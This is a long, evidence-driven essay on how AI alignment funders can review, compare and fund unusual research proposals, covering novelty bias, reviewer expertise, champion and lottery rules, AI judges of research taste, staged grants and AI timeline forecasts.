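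The studies also define "novel" differently. Boudreau and colleagues counted keyword pairs that no paper had ever used, while Azoulay and Greenblatt counted pairs first used in the past three years. A scientist could score highly on the second measure by following a trend. In late 2025, a proposal on emergent misalignment would have counted as novel by that standard, although dozens of people may already have been working on the topic. So when the NIH rewards novelty, it may partly be rewarding scientists for being up to date, which wouldn't help someone with an idea that nobody else is pursuing.

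Who makes the final decision also matters. A journal editor can overrule lukewarm reviewers to accept an exciting paper, and the editors in Teplitskiy's data did so regularly. NIH institutes mostly fund proposals in order of score until the money runs out, although their directors can make exceptions. Alignment philanthropy is closer to the journals. At Coefficient Giving, an investigator who believes in an odd proposal usually needs only one colleague to agree. That makes it easier to rescue a strange idea, and just as easy to reject one without asking an expert, as the medical editors did with 12 of their 14 most cited papers.

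### Bias or fair discount

Even where reviewers penalize novelty, the penalty may be deserved. If very novel plans fail more often than others, reviewers are right to mark them down. The penalty is a bias only if it is larger than the lower odds of success justify.

A funder needs to know whether reviewers mark strange proposals down too much or by the right amount. If they take off one point too many, a strange proposal with a score of 6 is as good as an ordinary one with a 7, and the stranger of two proposals with the same score is the better bet. The strong claim, that strangeness is evidence of promise, would then be true among proposals with equal scores, even if strange proposals did worse overall. But if the deduction is fair, a funder who adds a point back will pay for weaker work.

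Boudreau and colleagues lean towards bias as the explanation for the penalty. They argue that it can't just reflect weaker applicants, because it barely changed when the 2012 analysis included 27 measures of the author's publication record. That rules out one explanation, but good scientists can also have bad ideas, and a publication record doesn't show whether a particular strange idea would work.

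Their other argument is that the judges should have disagreed more about novel projects if those projects really had a wider range of outcomes. This doesn't follow, because judges can agree on the odds even when the possible outcomes vary widely. For example, everyone can agree that a lottery ticket has a one in a million chance of winning a fortune and otherwise wins nothing.

The judges had also scored each proposal for feasibility. In the 2012 analysis, those scores explained 23% of the novelty penalty, and that part looks fair. The other 77% could be bias, or it could reflect doubts that the judges didn't think of as feasibility, such as a suspicion that the result would be useless even if the experiment worked. In the 2016 article, the researchers concede they cannot rule out that more novel proposals simply have lower expected results.

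Azoulay and Greenblatt reasoned that funders should tolerate risk most where least is known, because exploration teaches the most there. They tested whether panels did this for new investigators and for novel research. Instead, the penalty for risk was larger for new investigators. It also tended to be larger for novel research, though this was clear on only two of the four measures. A defender of the panels could reply that more doubt is reasonable with beginners, because there is less evidence that they can handle a risky plan.

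The second test looks at later outcomes. If panels hold risky projects to a higher standard, the few they approve should do better than the rest. Patents cited papers from the riskier renewed grants more often, but on the "extreme outcomes" measure the result reversed after an adjustment for earlier productivity.

This comparison is flawed because average success rates can differ even when a panel holds risky and ordinary projects to the same standard. Suppose a panel funds anything with at least a 10% chance of success. The ordinary projects it funds all have a 12% chance. Half of the risky ones also have a 12% chance and the other half have a 40% chance, so they average 26%. To detect a higher standard, we need to compare the projects that barely got funded.

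A funder could test whether reviewers score strange proposals fairly by taking strange and ordinary proposals with the same borderline score and choosing which to fund by lottery. Some years later, people who don't know the original scores would judge the results. If the strange projects turned out better, the reviewers had been biased against them. If both kinds did equally well, the scores were fair, and if the strange ones did worse, the reviewers had been too generous to them. The judges would have to consider the size of the successes as well as their number, since one very large result could outweigh many failures.

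Such a test would need many grants. Suppose 12% of the strange projects and 6% of the ordinary ones proved fruitful. With a hundred of each, there would be a fair chance that the gap was luck, and it would take about three hundred of each to be reasonably sure it wasn't. Britain's Alignment Project funded 60 projects in total, so several funders would have to pool their records.

A cheaper but weaker method is to track the proposals that a funder rejected. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that scientists abandon between a third and a half of rejected projects, so the rest continue in some form. Grantmaking.ai, for example, could follow up on the proposals that its reviewers endorsed but it didn't fund. The projects that survive rejection are probably better or have more persistent authors, so their success rate would overstate that of rejected projects as a whole. But if this bias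 is the same for strange and ordinary projects, comparing their success rates would still be informative.

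## Designing a review that can find a good unusual proposal

In October 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited applicants whom the NIH's Transformative Research Award had rejected that year to send it the same proposals, along with any comments from the NIH's reviewers. The award supports high-risk work and funds 8 to 12 of the 150 to 300 proposals it receives each year, so its rejected proposals seemed a sensible place to look for good strange ideas that had not been funded. Within three weeks Open Philanthropy received 120 proposals, more than half of those the NIH had received that year.

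### What the second look found

Coefficient Giving's *Scientific Research Grants from the 2016 NIH Transformative Research Award RFP* describes its review of 120 proposals. A core team of four each read every abstract, and after about nine hours of discussion they kept 73 proposals. Each of these got one or two written evaluations, which took three to four hours apiece, and the team discussed them for another 18 hours. About 20 went forward, outside experts read some of those, and four received grants worth a total of $10.8 million. The review took about 360 days.

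The team's opinions of the proposals were almost unrelated to the NIH's. *Our ‘Second Chance’ Program for NIH Transformative Research Applicants* (Youngs, 2017) reports that 44% of the proposals that passed the team's first screening had also passed the NIH's first round, as had 40% of the team's final 15. The share was about the same among the proposals the team rejected.

The two funders wanted different things, so their disagreement doesn't mean that reviewing is random. Open Philanthropy was looking for the largest humanitarian benefit, and the NIH for work that overturns paradigms. The set also lacked the 12 proposals that the NIH had liked best. When the team later rated those 12 abstracts in a blind ranking, the abstracts averaged 3.6 out of 5, and all of them would have survived the first cut. So the two funders mostly agreed about the NIH's winners and disagreed about the rest. A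 second opinion on the rest may be worth paying for, though the exercise doesn't show whose opinion was better.

The team was more surprised by how ordinary the proposals were. Many seemed no more novel than those in a typical call, and Youngs suspects that applicants write what they think will get through a panel. If that's right, a funder who wants strange proposals has to change the review rules in advance and announce the change, because reviewing the rejected proposals again won't turn up ideas that applicants held back.

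Three of the grants went to an instrument for reading the sequence of single protein molecules, a study of how the yellow fever virus exploits its host's cells, and a stem cell treatment for damaged livers. The largest, $6.4 million, went to the project that the team considered clearly unusual. Stephen Johnston of Arizona State University wanted to test a vaccine meant to prevent many kinds of cancer in dogs. It contained 31 protein fragments that arise from errors in how tumours process RNA. These fragments occur in several types of cancer, according to AZBio's *Calviri Announces Completion of Groundbreaking Preventative Canine Cancer Vaccine Trial*. MRCVSonline's *Canine cancer vaccine trial gets underway* reported that Johnston admitted at the start that the vaccine might not work.

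The trial's design, at least, was fair. Healthy pet dogs randomly received either the vaccine or a placebo, lived at home and had two check-ups a year until May 2024 (CSU Animal Cancer Center, *Vaccination Against Canine Cancer Study*). Johnston's company, Calviri, then announced that it had completed the trial of 804 dogs, with positive outcomes for cancer prevention (Yankowicz (2024), *Completion of canine cancer vaccination clinical trial*). Pharmacy Times' *canines are leading the fight against human cancer* reports that the dog data have already led to human trials. But dvm360's *Striving to end canine cancer with vaccinations*, written in the trial's last year, says human research would follow a successful dog vaccine, so the report of human trials needs confirming.

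A company's description of its own product is weak evidence compared with the number of tumours in each group. Youngs had also warned in 2017 that the trial was "somewhat underpowered", meaning too small to detect the likely effects reliably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the 400 or so dogs on placebo develop cancer within five years. Luck alone would move the difference between the groups by about 3 percentage points in either direction. A vaccine that prevented one cancer in ten would lower the rate from 30% to 27%, and a trial of this size would miss that effect about five times in six. A large reduction would settle whether the vaccine works, and so make the grant fruitful, but a small reduction or none would leave the question open.

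### Whom to ask

An unusual proposal has few close experts. In the medical grant competition that Boudreau and colleagues studied, the judges who knew a topic best gave the lowest scores, about a point out of ten below the judges who knew it least. A proposal that nobody on the panel understands well may therefore score higher than it should. Suppose three outsiders give a strange proposal an average of 6.5, while three specialists give an ordinary one 6.0. The judges' difference in expertise could explain the whole gap. This effect works against the penalty for novelty, and a funder who sees only the final scores can't tell which was larger.

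Boudreau and colleagues found in an experiment that reviewers give higher scores to proposals far from their own knowledge, but people often get this backwards. Good Science Project's *A Top Scientist’s Ideas as to NIH* (2025), an essay by an anonymous senior scientist, argues for panels that mix fields and cites the experiment as showing that reviewers give such proposals lower scores. Mixed panels may still be a good idea, but the reason can't be that distant reviewers are harsher. The essay also concedes that most reviewers may be quite weak outside their own field.

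*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some direct evidence from alignment. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals and then discussed their disagreements in pairs. In the transcripts, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. In another 9%, one of the two researchers didn't know about relevant earlier work. Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies organise reviewing around people's narrower areas of expertise.

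A proposal that joins two fields is hard to review well. For example, Bergemann and Morris's project applies the economics of information to what an AI system should remember. An economist can judge the economics, and an alignment researcher can judge whether the answer would matter. But if each scores only their own half, nobody checks whether the economics applies to the AI system, which is the new part of the proposal. The economist may not realise that a language model doesn't behave like the rational agent the theorem assumes, and the alignment researcher may not realise that the theorem assumes one. The two should therefore talk before they score, and the funder should record how close each reviewer's expertise was to the topic.

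### What to show them

The NIH tried hiding applicants' identities in the 2021 round of the same transformative programme. An editorial board of senior scientists first read only each project's aims. Specialists then read the aims and the research plan, and the board gave the surviving applications preliminary scores. The board saw the complete applications, with names, only after this scoring, and then set final scores.

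Tinkle, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of an NIH Anonymized Review Process*, surveyed the people involved. No board member who responded had been able to identify an applicant. Among the specialists who responded, 20 (19%) said they had, and 17 of those had between them recognised the applicants behind 15 of the 54 applications at that stage. Anonymity works less well the closer a reviewer is to the topic. It would probably work even less well in alignment, where Arb Research counted about three full-time researchers on the learning-theoretic agenda, so a specialist who reads a proposal on it can guess who wrote it.

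Anonymity didn't clearly change who won. Applicants were more diverse in gender, race and ethnicity than in the previous decade, but winners were more diverse only in race, and there were too few winners to draw conclusions. Applicants did not come from a wider range of institutions. Tinkle and colleagues mainly asked whether anonymity held, whether reviewers had enough information and whether diversity rose. A funder of strange ideas would want to know whether the panel chose more unusual projects, which was not one of the study's main questions.

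A quarter of the applicants who responded said they had applied because anonymous review might be less biased. If panels mostly see conventional proposals because unconventional people expect to lose and don't apply, anonymity's effect on who applies could matter more than any effect on the scores.

Anonymity makes it hard for applicants to show they are able to do the work. Almost all of those surveyed had trouble with this, and reviewers wanted to know more about the applicants' experience, resources and earlier data. For a strange project, the applicant's record may be the best evidence that it is feasible. The NIH's sequence is a reasonable compromise because the board eventually sees the record. A funder can easily copy it by having reviewers score the idea before and after learning the applicant's name, and keeping both scores. A reviewer who raises a score from 4 to 7 after seeing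 a famous name should have to explain why.

Baig and colleagues traced 17% of disagreements to one researcher having misread the proposal and another 6% to text that confused both. A funder could ask each reviewer to restate the project in two sentences and let the applicant correct them. This would help unusual proposals most, since reviewers can't fill in the gaps from memory as they do with familiar work. The Good Science Project proposes varying the format from round to round, with short concept notes, recorded presentations or back-of-the-envelope calculations, so that experienced applicants can't win by knowing the formula.

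### Combining three reviewers' scores

In this invented example, three reviewers score two proposals out of 10, and the funder pays for any proposal with an average score of at least 6.

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unusual proposal** | 9 | 4 | 3 | 5.3 |
| **Ordinary proposal** | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.3 |

A panel that averages scores funds the ordinary proposal and declines the unusual one. A champion rule, which lets one reviewer overrule the panel, would fund the unusual one because of the 9. Denmark's Villum Foundation uses such a rule in its Villum Experiment programme for ideas that challenge the norm. Reviewers read applications without names, and each can pick one to fund regardless of what the others think.

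Each reviewer should get only one such pick. If any score of 9 or more won a grant instead, some mediocre proposals would win by luck. In Boudreau's experiment, luck moved single scores by about 1.7 points. With that much noise, a proposal that deserves 5.5 has about a 2% chance of getting at least a 9 from any one reviewer. The chance that at least one reviewer scores it that high is about 6% with three reviewers and 18% with ten, so a funder who added reviewers to be more careful would fund more mediocre work. A single pick each avoids this because reviewers have to compare the proposal with everything else they have read.

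A champion rule also helps less against bias than it seems. If all three reviewers take two points off for strangeness, a score of 9 becomes a 7 and the proposal has no champion. The rule helps proposals that divide reviewers. But Boudreau's team and Teplitskiy's both found that reviewers disagreed no more about novel work than about other work. So the rule would save some strange proposals and some ordinary ones, but miss a strange proposal that everyone finds mildly off-putting.

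Whether a champion should overrule the other reviewers depends on why they disagree. Another reviewer may have misread the proposal, or the champion may not know that somebody tried the idea in 2023 and it failed. Discussion can correct either mistake. The case for letting the champion decide is strongest when the reviewers still disagree afterwards about how well the method will work or how much the answer matters, because neither side is plainly wrong. Open Philanthropy gave great weight to a single enthusiastic reviewer when it raised its support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Champions should at least write down their reasons before the money goes out, so that the funder can later compare these grants with those that won on their average score.

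The Survival and Flourishing Fund allocates money in a way that gives weight to champions. It asks several recommenders how valuable each additional sum would be to each organisation. A program then simulates the recommenders taking turns to spend, each on whatever they value most given what the others have already funded. The simplified example below uses invented numbers. Each figure is the value per dollar that a recommender assigns to a project, up to the amount the project can use.

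| | Unusual project (needs $100,000) | Ordinary project (needs $150,000) | Second ordinary project (needs $150,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommender 1** | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| **Recommender 2** | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| **Recommender 3** | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| **Average** | 3.7 | 6.3 | 4.7 |

The fund has $300,000 to spend. If it went by the averages, it would give the two ordinary projects $150,000 each and the unusual one nothing. If the recommenders instead took turns allocating $50,000 at a time, Recommender 1 would use both turns to fund the unusual project, which would get its full $100,000. Recommenders 2 and 3 would each put their first $50,000 into the first ordinary project, and Recommender 2 would complete its funding on the second turn. Recommender 3 would then give the remaining $50,000 to the second ordinary project, which would get only that amount.

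Under this procedure, a recommender can decline to fund a project but can't block it. That helps strange ideas, but it is dangerous if a project could do harm. Recommenders 2 and 3 may have scored the unusual project at 1 because they think it is useless or reckless, and both reasons have the same effect on the result. A funder could let recommenders enter negative values or raise safety objections separately. Recommenders also have a reason to understate how much they like a popular project if they expect others to pay for it.

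### Drawing lots for the close calls

With three reviewers and the same noise of 1.7 points, chance shifts a proposal's average score by about 1 point (1.7 divided by the square root of 3) and the gap between two proposals by about 1.4 points. The unusual proposal in the first example trailed the ordinary one by 1.0, so three other reviewers might well have reversed the order.

In a partial lottery, the funder supports the clear winners, rejects the clear losers and draws lots among the rest. If the middle band runs from 5 to 7 and there is enough money for half of it, both proposals have a 50% chance. A funder using average scores would have rejected one of them, and a funder using the champion rule would have funded it. Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots for its Explorer Grants, which support potentially transformative medical research. Its reviewers decide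 only whether a proposal is potentially transformative and could work, and every proposal that passes has the same chance. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when its panels can't separate the last few candidates.

A lottery ignores whatever the reviewers knew about the proposals in it. Reviewers' opinions predicted citations even among the papers that economics journals rejected, so scores within the middle band probably contain some information. The band should therefore be no wider than the score differences that chance could produce. With fourteen reviewers, as in the medical competition, chance moves the average score by less than half a point, so there is much less reason to draw lots.

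Lotteries don't favour strange proposals either. They only stop reviewers from using small differences in score as an excuse for choosing the safer project. If the whole panel takes off two points for novelty, a strange proposal that deserved a 6.5 gets a 4.5 and never reaches the draw. New Zealand's approach may do better here, because a sceptical reviewer can still answer yes to "could this work?" But a low bar and a random draw also reward anyone who submits ten proposals instead of one, which a chatbot makes easy, so a funder would need to limit entries per person.

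### How well anyone judges alignment proposals

All of these rules assume that the scores mean something. The best test of that for alignment is TASTE, and its results are sobering.

Baig and colleagues had ten researchers score 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote in answer to 45 research questions. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, and four of them scored the proposals for each question. They had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, then 60 minutes to discuss them with a partner and revise their scores. That is about six minutes of reading and four of discussion per proposal, far less than the three to four hours that Open Philanthropy's team spent on each written evaluation.

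Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After discussion, the overall figure was 49%. Agreement rose only for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence, which matched those of researchers outside the discussion 59% of the time before it and 68% after. A funder could ask reviewers how confident they are and give little weight to scores from those who are unsure, even after a long meeting.

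The benchmark keeps only confident judgments made after discussion, and only pairs that the researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. That leaves 92 pairs, on which Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement at 77%. A stricter comparison, covering only 50 of the pairs, gives 83%. Both figures come from pairs selected because someone saw a clear difference. A grantmaker's hard cases look more like the pairs the researchers filtered out, where agreement was close to chance.

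Reviewers might agree more in a real review round. The TASTE proposals were all written by one model in one style and filtered several times, so they were probably closer in quality than proposals from an open call. But they were empirical projects, and reviewers may agree even less on a mathematical agenda that needs ten years.

AI models did no better than the unfiltered researchers. The best, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to 50%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Some models changed their estimate by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs written for different questions, apparently because it gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question when both were written for the same one. The comparison with researchers is slightly unfair because only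 the researchers had a partner to talk to. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after Fable 5 and were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance.

TASTE measures agreement with ten researchers, not whether a project would succeed. If all ten dismissed a neglected idea that later proved fruitful, a model that recognised its promise would lose points. Similarly, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares proposals that AI systems write from the literature up to 2025 with what each research community published in 2026, so a good idea that the community ignored counts as a miss. *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) does measure an outcome, how fast papers collected citations. Models of late 2025 were poor at predicting which of two projects would do better by that measure, though citation speed is a poor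 measure of success for neglected work.

MATS, a fellowship that places new AI safety researchers with mentors, has tried testing research taste directly. As an exercise, 393 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the scores with whether mentors later put the applicant on their ranked lists. An applicant who made a list had a higher score than one who didn't in 63% of pairs. MATS's usual composite score for skills and experience did about as well, at 62%. The two scores were almost unrelated, so using both should work better than using either alone.

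The exercise was also easy to fake. MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI tools, and they averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the honest top group's 64.4. Mentors ranked only 12% of them, compared with 47% of the top group. A funder might use an exercise like this to choose reviewers, but only under supervision. It too predicts what mentors thought of people, and there is no evidence yet on whose research turned out well.

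There is somewhat firmer evidence on the narrower task of finding flaws in a plan. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the results from 1,099 machine-learning papers submitted to ICLR and asked 12 AI models whether each planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis. They compared the answers with human reviewers' soundness scores for the full papers. With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 92% of the sound plans and 74% of the unsound ones. When told to reject anything not clearly strong, they approved 36% of the sound plans and 20% of the unsound ones.

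Dividing the first number in each pair by the second gives the likelihood ratio of an AI approval as a sign of soundness. It is about 1.2 with the ordinary prompt and 1.8 with the strict one, compared with 6 for the test of content in the earlier illustration, so a grantmaker would learn very little from one of these models' approvals. For 327 of the proposals, Ho and colleagues also had labels from experts who had seen only the plan. With those labels, unsound plans still got through 65% of the time. These models are older than today's best, and they did catch gross errors. When the researchers planted a severe mismatch between hypothesis and experiment in 100 sound plans, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. A model is therefore useful for spotting obvious mistakes in applications, as long as nobody treats its approval as a recommendation.

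AI models are much better at designing experiments once somebody has chosen the problem. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models and 24 human experts the same eight open-ended research tasks and measured how much computing each needed to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best expert attempts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. So when two reviewers disagree about whether a strange method works, a funder could have a model design a small experiment to test it, which may be more informative than asking the model for a third score.

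### Questions for the review form

These questions follow from the evidence, and reviewers should answer the first four before they see the author's name or anyone else's scores.

1. What would this project do, and what would we learn from it? (Two sentences, which the applicant can correct.)
2. Which parts of it do you know from your own work, and which are you judging from outside?
3. Could it work? If not, which step fails?
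4. What score do you give it, and is your confidence weak, medium or strong?
5. If you disagree with another reviewer, is it about what the proposal means, about earlier work, about how well the method will perform, or about what is worth knowing?
6. What is the smallest experiment or worked example that would change your mind?
7. Did your score change when you learned who the author was, and why?
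8. If you could fund one proposal in this round against the wishes of the panel, would it be this one?

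## Deciding how much to fund, and in what stages

A strange proposal that does well in review often still has a low chance of success. People who want to fund it anyway usually argue that unusual agendas have more varied results than ordinary work, and that a few huge successes can make up for many failures.

### Many shots on goal

AE Studio tries many alignment ideas that each have a small chance of mattering, and provides researchers with engineers, managers and computing power so they can find out quickly which ones work. It takes this approach because it thinks most of the plausible directions are unexplored, since talent and money go to a handful of agendas. The company came to alignment from brain-computer interfaces, and its early ideas included training AI systems on signals read from people's brains and copying the mechanisms behind human empathy.

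Even if each neglected approach is unlikely to be crucial, a large group may well include one that is. If 100 approaches each have an independent 1% chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one is crucial is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,000 approaches, it is over 99.9%.

But nobody knows that the figure is 1%. In medicine, only about one ignored paper in a thousand later took off. If each approach had a 0.1% chance, 100 approaches would have less than a 10% chance of including a crucial one. It is also doubtful that the approaches succeed or fail independently. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no approach of this kind can work in time, and otherwise each has a 2% chance. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success with 100 approaches drops to 43%, and adding more approaches can't raise it above 50%.

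The 2026 appeal for openly weird projects goes further. Its author believes most current AI safety work will make no difference. Weird projects may be just as useless on average, but their results vary more, so one of them is more likely to change the outcome completely. Some of those results could be very bad, but the author argues that if humanity is going to die out anyway, a weird project that backfires is no worse than a normal one that achieves nothing.

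Startup founders reason in a similar way. A company about to go bankrupt has little to lose by gambling, though a profitable one would be foolish to do the same. The founder of FedEx is supposed to have taken the company's last $5,000 to Las Vegas and won enough at blackjack to pay a fuel bill.

### How sure of disaster a funder has to be

The claim that the bad outcomes are equally bad depends on how likely disaster is without the project. Let *q* be the chance that things go well without it. Let *a* be the chance that the project saves a future that would otherwise have gone badly, and *b* the chance that it ruins one that would have gone well. Then

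$$\text{change in the chance of a good outcome} = (1-q)\,a - q\,b$$

An invented project with *a* = 1% and *b* = 3% is three times as likely to ruin a future that would have gone well as to save one that would have gone badly. If *q* is 5%, the project still raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.8 percentage points, because a good outcome was already unlikely. If *q* is 50%, it lowers that chance by 1 percentage point. The project breaks even when *q* is 25%. So the appeal makes sense to someone who is nearly certain of extinction, but a funder who thinks the odds are about even should turn this project down.

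Even a very pessimistic funder should ask why they put *q* at 5%. They may think the outcome is still open but will probably be bad, in which case an unexpected project could change it. Or they may think alignment is probably hopeless, with a 5% chance that it turns out to be easy. If it is hopeless, hardly any project can help, so *a* is tiny. If it is easy, a reckless project can still do damage. With *a* at 0.1% and *b* at 3%, the project does slightly more harm than good even when *q* is only 5%.

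### Who bears the cost of a failure

Critics of the appeal worry about the field's reputation. The author replies that extinction is the default either way, but this argument again works only for someone who is nearly certain of that. Reputational damage also harms people who had no say in the grant, such as those trying to persuade officials to take AI risk seriously. But this objection is mainly about public campaigns and political stunts. A mathematician's failure to prove a strange theorem does little harm to anyone's reputation, so a funder of research can usually give reputation little weight.

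The risk of speeding up AI is harder to dismiss. AE Studio deliberately looks for alignment methods that also make models more capable, because it expects developers to keep those methods and strip out the others as models improve. The usual defence, that a small laboratory adds almost nothing to what the big companies already do, may be true. But it is hard to reconcile with the variance argument, which depends on the same laboratory having a chance of changing the outcome. A method important enough to make advanced AI safe could also have an important effect on capabilities. A grantmaker should ask what would happen if a company adopted only the part that improves performance.

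Unusual projects can also divide the field's effort, which matters most in small agendas. The learning-theoretic agenda had about three full-time researchers in 2025, so it would lose about a third of its staff if one left to pursue a new idea. Money is less of a problem, since the large funders are growing faster than the supply of people who can do the work. A grantmaker can therefore ask what the applicants would do without the grant. Alignment loses a lot if an experienced researcher drops a working project, but very little if the applicant is a neuroscientist who would otherwise stay in neuroscience.

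Even if a project avoids all these harms, variance has no value in itself. A funder who pays for a hundred projects in full gets roughly the sum of their average results, however widely the individual results vary. Variance helps when the funder can stop funding failures early and spend the savings on projects that might still succeed. The successes also have to be large, because a long shot that can produce at best one more useful paper can't make up for the money spent on the attempts that failed.

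### A small grant first

Staged funding lets a funder stop early. The funder makes a small first grant for a test and pays the rest only if the project meets a standard that both sides agreed in advance. For example, Silverstein and Ganguli's alternative optimiser is supposed to make training follow a known probability distribution. A first grant could pay for training a few hundred small networks and checking whether the solutions follow that distribution.

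The numbers in this example are invented. An unusual agenda costs $1 million and has a 3% chance of producing 100 units of value. Ordinary work costs the same and has a 40% chance of producing 5 units. If the funder pays for everything at the start, the unusual agenda returns an average of 3 units per $1 million, and ordinary work returns 2.

Now let the funder spend the first $100,000 of each $1 million on a probe that 80% of the good projects pass and 20% of the bad ones. It is easiest to follow with 1,000 projects of each kind:

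| | Unusual, 3% chance | Unusual, 1% chance | Ordinary, 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good projects** | 30 | 10 | 400 |
| **Good projects that pass** | 24 | 8 | 320 |
| **Bad projects that pass** | 194 | 198 | 120 |
| **Cost of probes** | $100M | $100M | $100M |
| **Cost of finishing those that pass** | $196M | $185M | $396M |
| **Total value** | 2,400 units | 800 units | 1,600 units |
| **Return per $1M, staged** | 8.1 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
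| **Return per $1M, paid in full at the start** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The probe helps the unusual agenda more because most unusual agendas fail, so it prevents more waste. It nearly triples the return on the 3% agenda, to 8.1, but raises the return on ordinary work only from 2 to 3.2. Most of the unusual projects that pass are still bad (194 of 218), so passing the probe doesn't mean the agenda will probably succeed.

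If the unusual agenda has only a 1% chance of success, its staged return is 2.8, which is lower than the return on ordinary work. The two returns are equal when the agenda's chance of success is about 1.2% with the probe, or 2% without it. Nobody can tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance by reading a proposal, so a funder shouldn't treat the 8.1 return as a reason to fund every long shot. But funding in stages does let a funder explore ideas that would be bad bets if it had to pay for everything at once.

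To try other numbers, use

$$\text{return per \$1M} = \frac{p\,g\,V}{k + (1-k)\,[\,p\,g + (1-p)\,f\,]}$$

where *p* is the chance that the project is good, *V* is what a good one is worth, *g* and *f* are the shares of good and bad projects that pass, and *k* is the cost of the probe in millions. A better probe isn't always worth the extra money. One that costs $300,000 and passes 90% of good projects and 10% of bad ones would give the 3% agenda a return of 7.0, less than the rougher and cheaper probe does.

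The bigger danger is that the probe works for ordinary agendas but not for unusual ones. Suppose 20% of the bad unusual agendas still pass, but only 30% of the good ones do, because most of the good ones can't show much after six months. The return falls from 8.1 to 3.2, about the same as for ordinary work, and the funder abandons 21 of the 30 good agendas. If the probe's result is unrelated to quality and 20% of both kinds pass, the return is 2.1, which is worse than paying in full without a probe.

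Returns per dollar are also the wrong guide when money is plentiful and good proposals are scarce. Funding all 1,000 unusual agendas in full would cost $704 million more than using the probe, but it would produce 3,000 units instead of 2,400. A funder should skip the probe if its best other use for that money would return no more than 0.8 units per $1 million. A funder could be in this position if its budget has grown faster than its list of good applicants.

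Probes also take up grantmakers' time. Coefficient Giving expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million a year, which would take more than 300 grants of $100,000. Giving one organisation several million dollars to run the probes would be more practical, as long as it reports the failures.

A small funder should expect no successes. Funding ten of the 3% agendas in stages would cost about $3 million on average, with a 78% chance that none would succeed. Funding 50 would cost about $15 million and give a 70% chance of at least one success. A funder who plans to try three strange ideas and then decide whether strangeness is a useful signal will probably learn nothing.

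### Longer grants for people

Researchers who must show results in six months may choose a safer version of their idea, a drawback of short first grants that the illustration leaves out. The best evidence for giving them more time comes from medicine.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, appoints scientists for several years at a time, leaves them free to change direction and tolerates early failure. NIH grants usually have shorter review cycles and a plan of what the project will deliver. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had similar records and had won prizes early in their careers. They tracked how each group's work changed over time, giving more weight to the NIH-funded scientists who most resembled the HHMI investigators.

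Judging by the comparison, HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than they would have without the appointment, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. Their subject keywords changed in ways that suggest they were trying new topics. So the appointments seem to have produced both more successes and more failures, as the variance argument predicts.

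The study can't show that patience caused all of this. HHMI chose its investigators, and its reviewers may have noticed promise that doesn't appear in a publication record. Its scientists also received generous funding and prestige along with the extra time, and Azoulay and colleagues could not separate the effects of these. Everyone in the comparison was already an accomplished biologist, so the result is much stronger evidence for giving a long grant to an established researcher like Jacob Tsimerman than to an unknown applicant with a strange theory.

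Still, a funder can combine patience with stages by using the probe to check whether the idea has a fatal flaw. An honestly reported negative result shouldn't count against the applicant's next application. If the project passes, the second grant can run for years without further deadlines. An applicant with a strong record could skip the probe. Setting aside the money for the second grant at the start would also help, because few people will leave a secure job for $100,000 and a vague promise of more.

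### If AI researchers arrive in 2027

Funders who make a multi-year grant assume the result will still matter when it arrives. Late recognition often takes decades, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks human researchers may have much less time left than that.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much.

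Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. They take this to mean that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR wouldn't be surprised if the total speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The simple extrapolations by Lifland's group put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and one version of the group's more detailed model puts it in February 2027.

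These forecasts can change quickly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. In the spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their views had barely changed. At that time even Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029. Three months later, all of them expected it in 2027.

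A funder who believes the November forecast should favour unusual work that can produce a result within months, such as a new training method that researchers can try on existing models. New ways to check research done by AI systems also belong here, since people will need those first. A strange idea may also be worth funding if a few months' work could turn it into a precise problem for AI researchers to take over.
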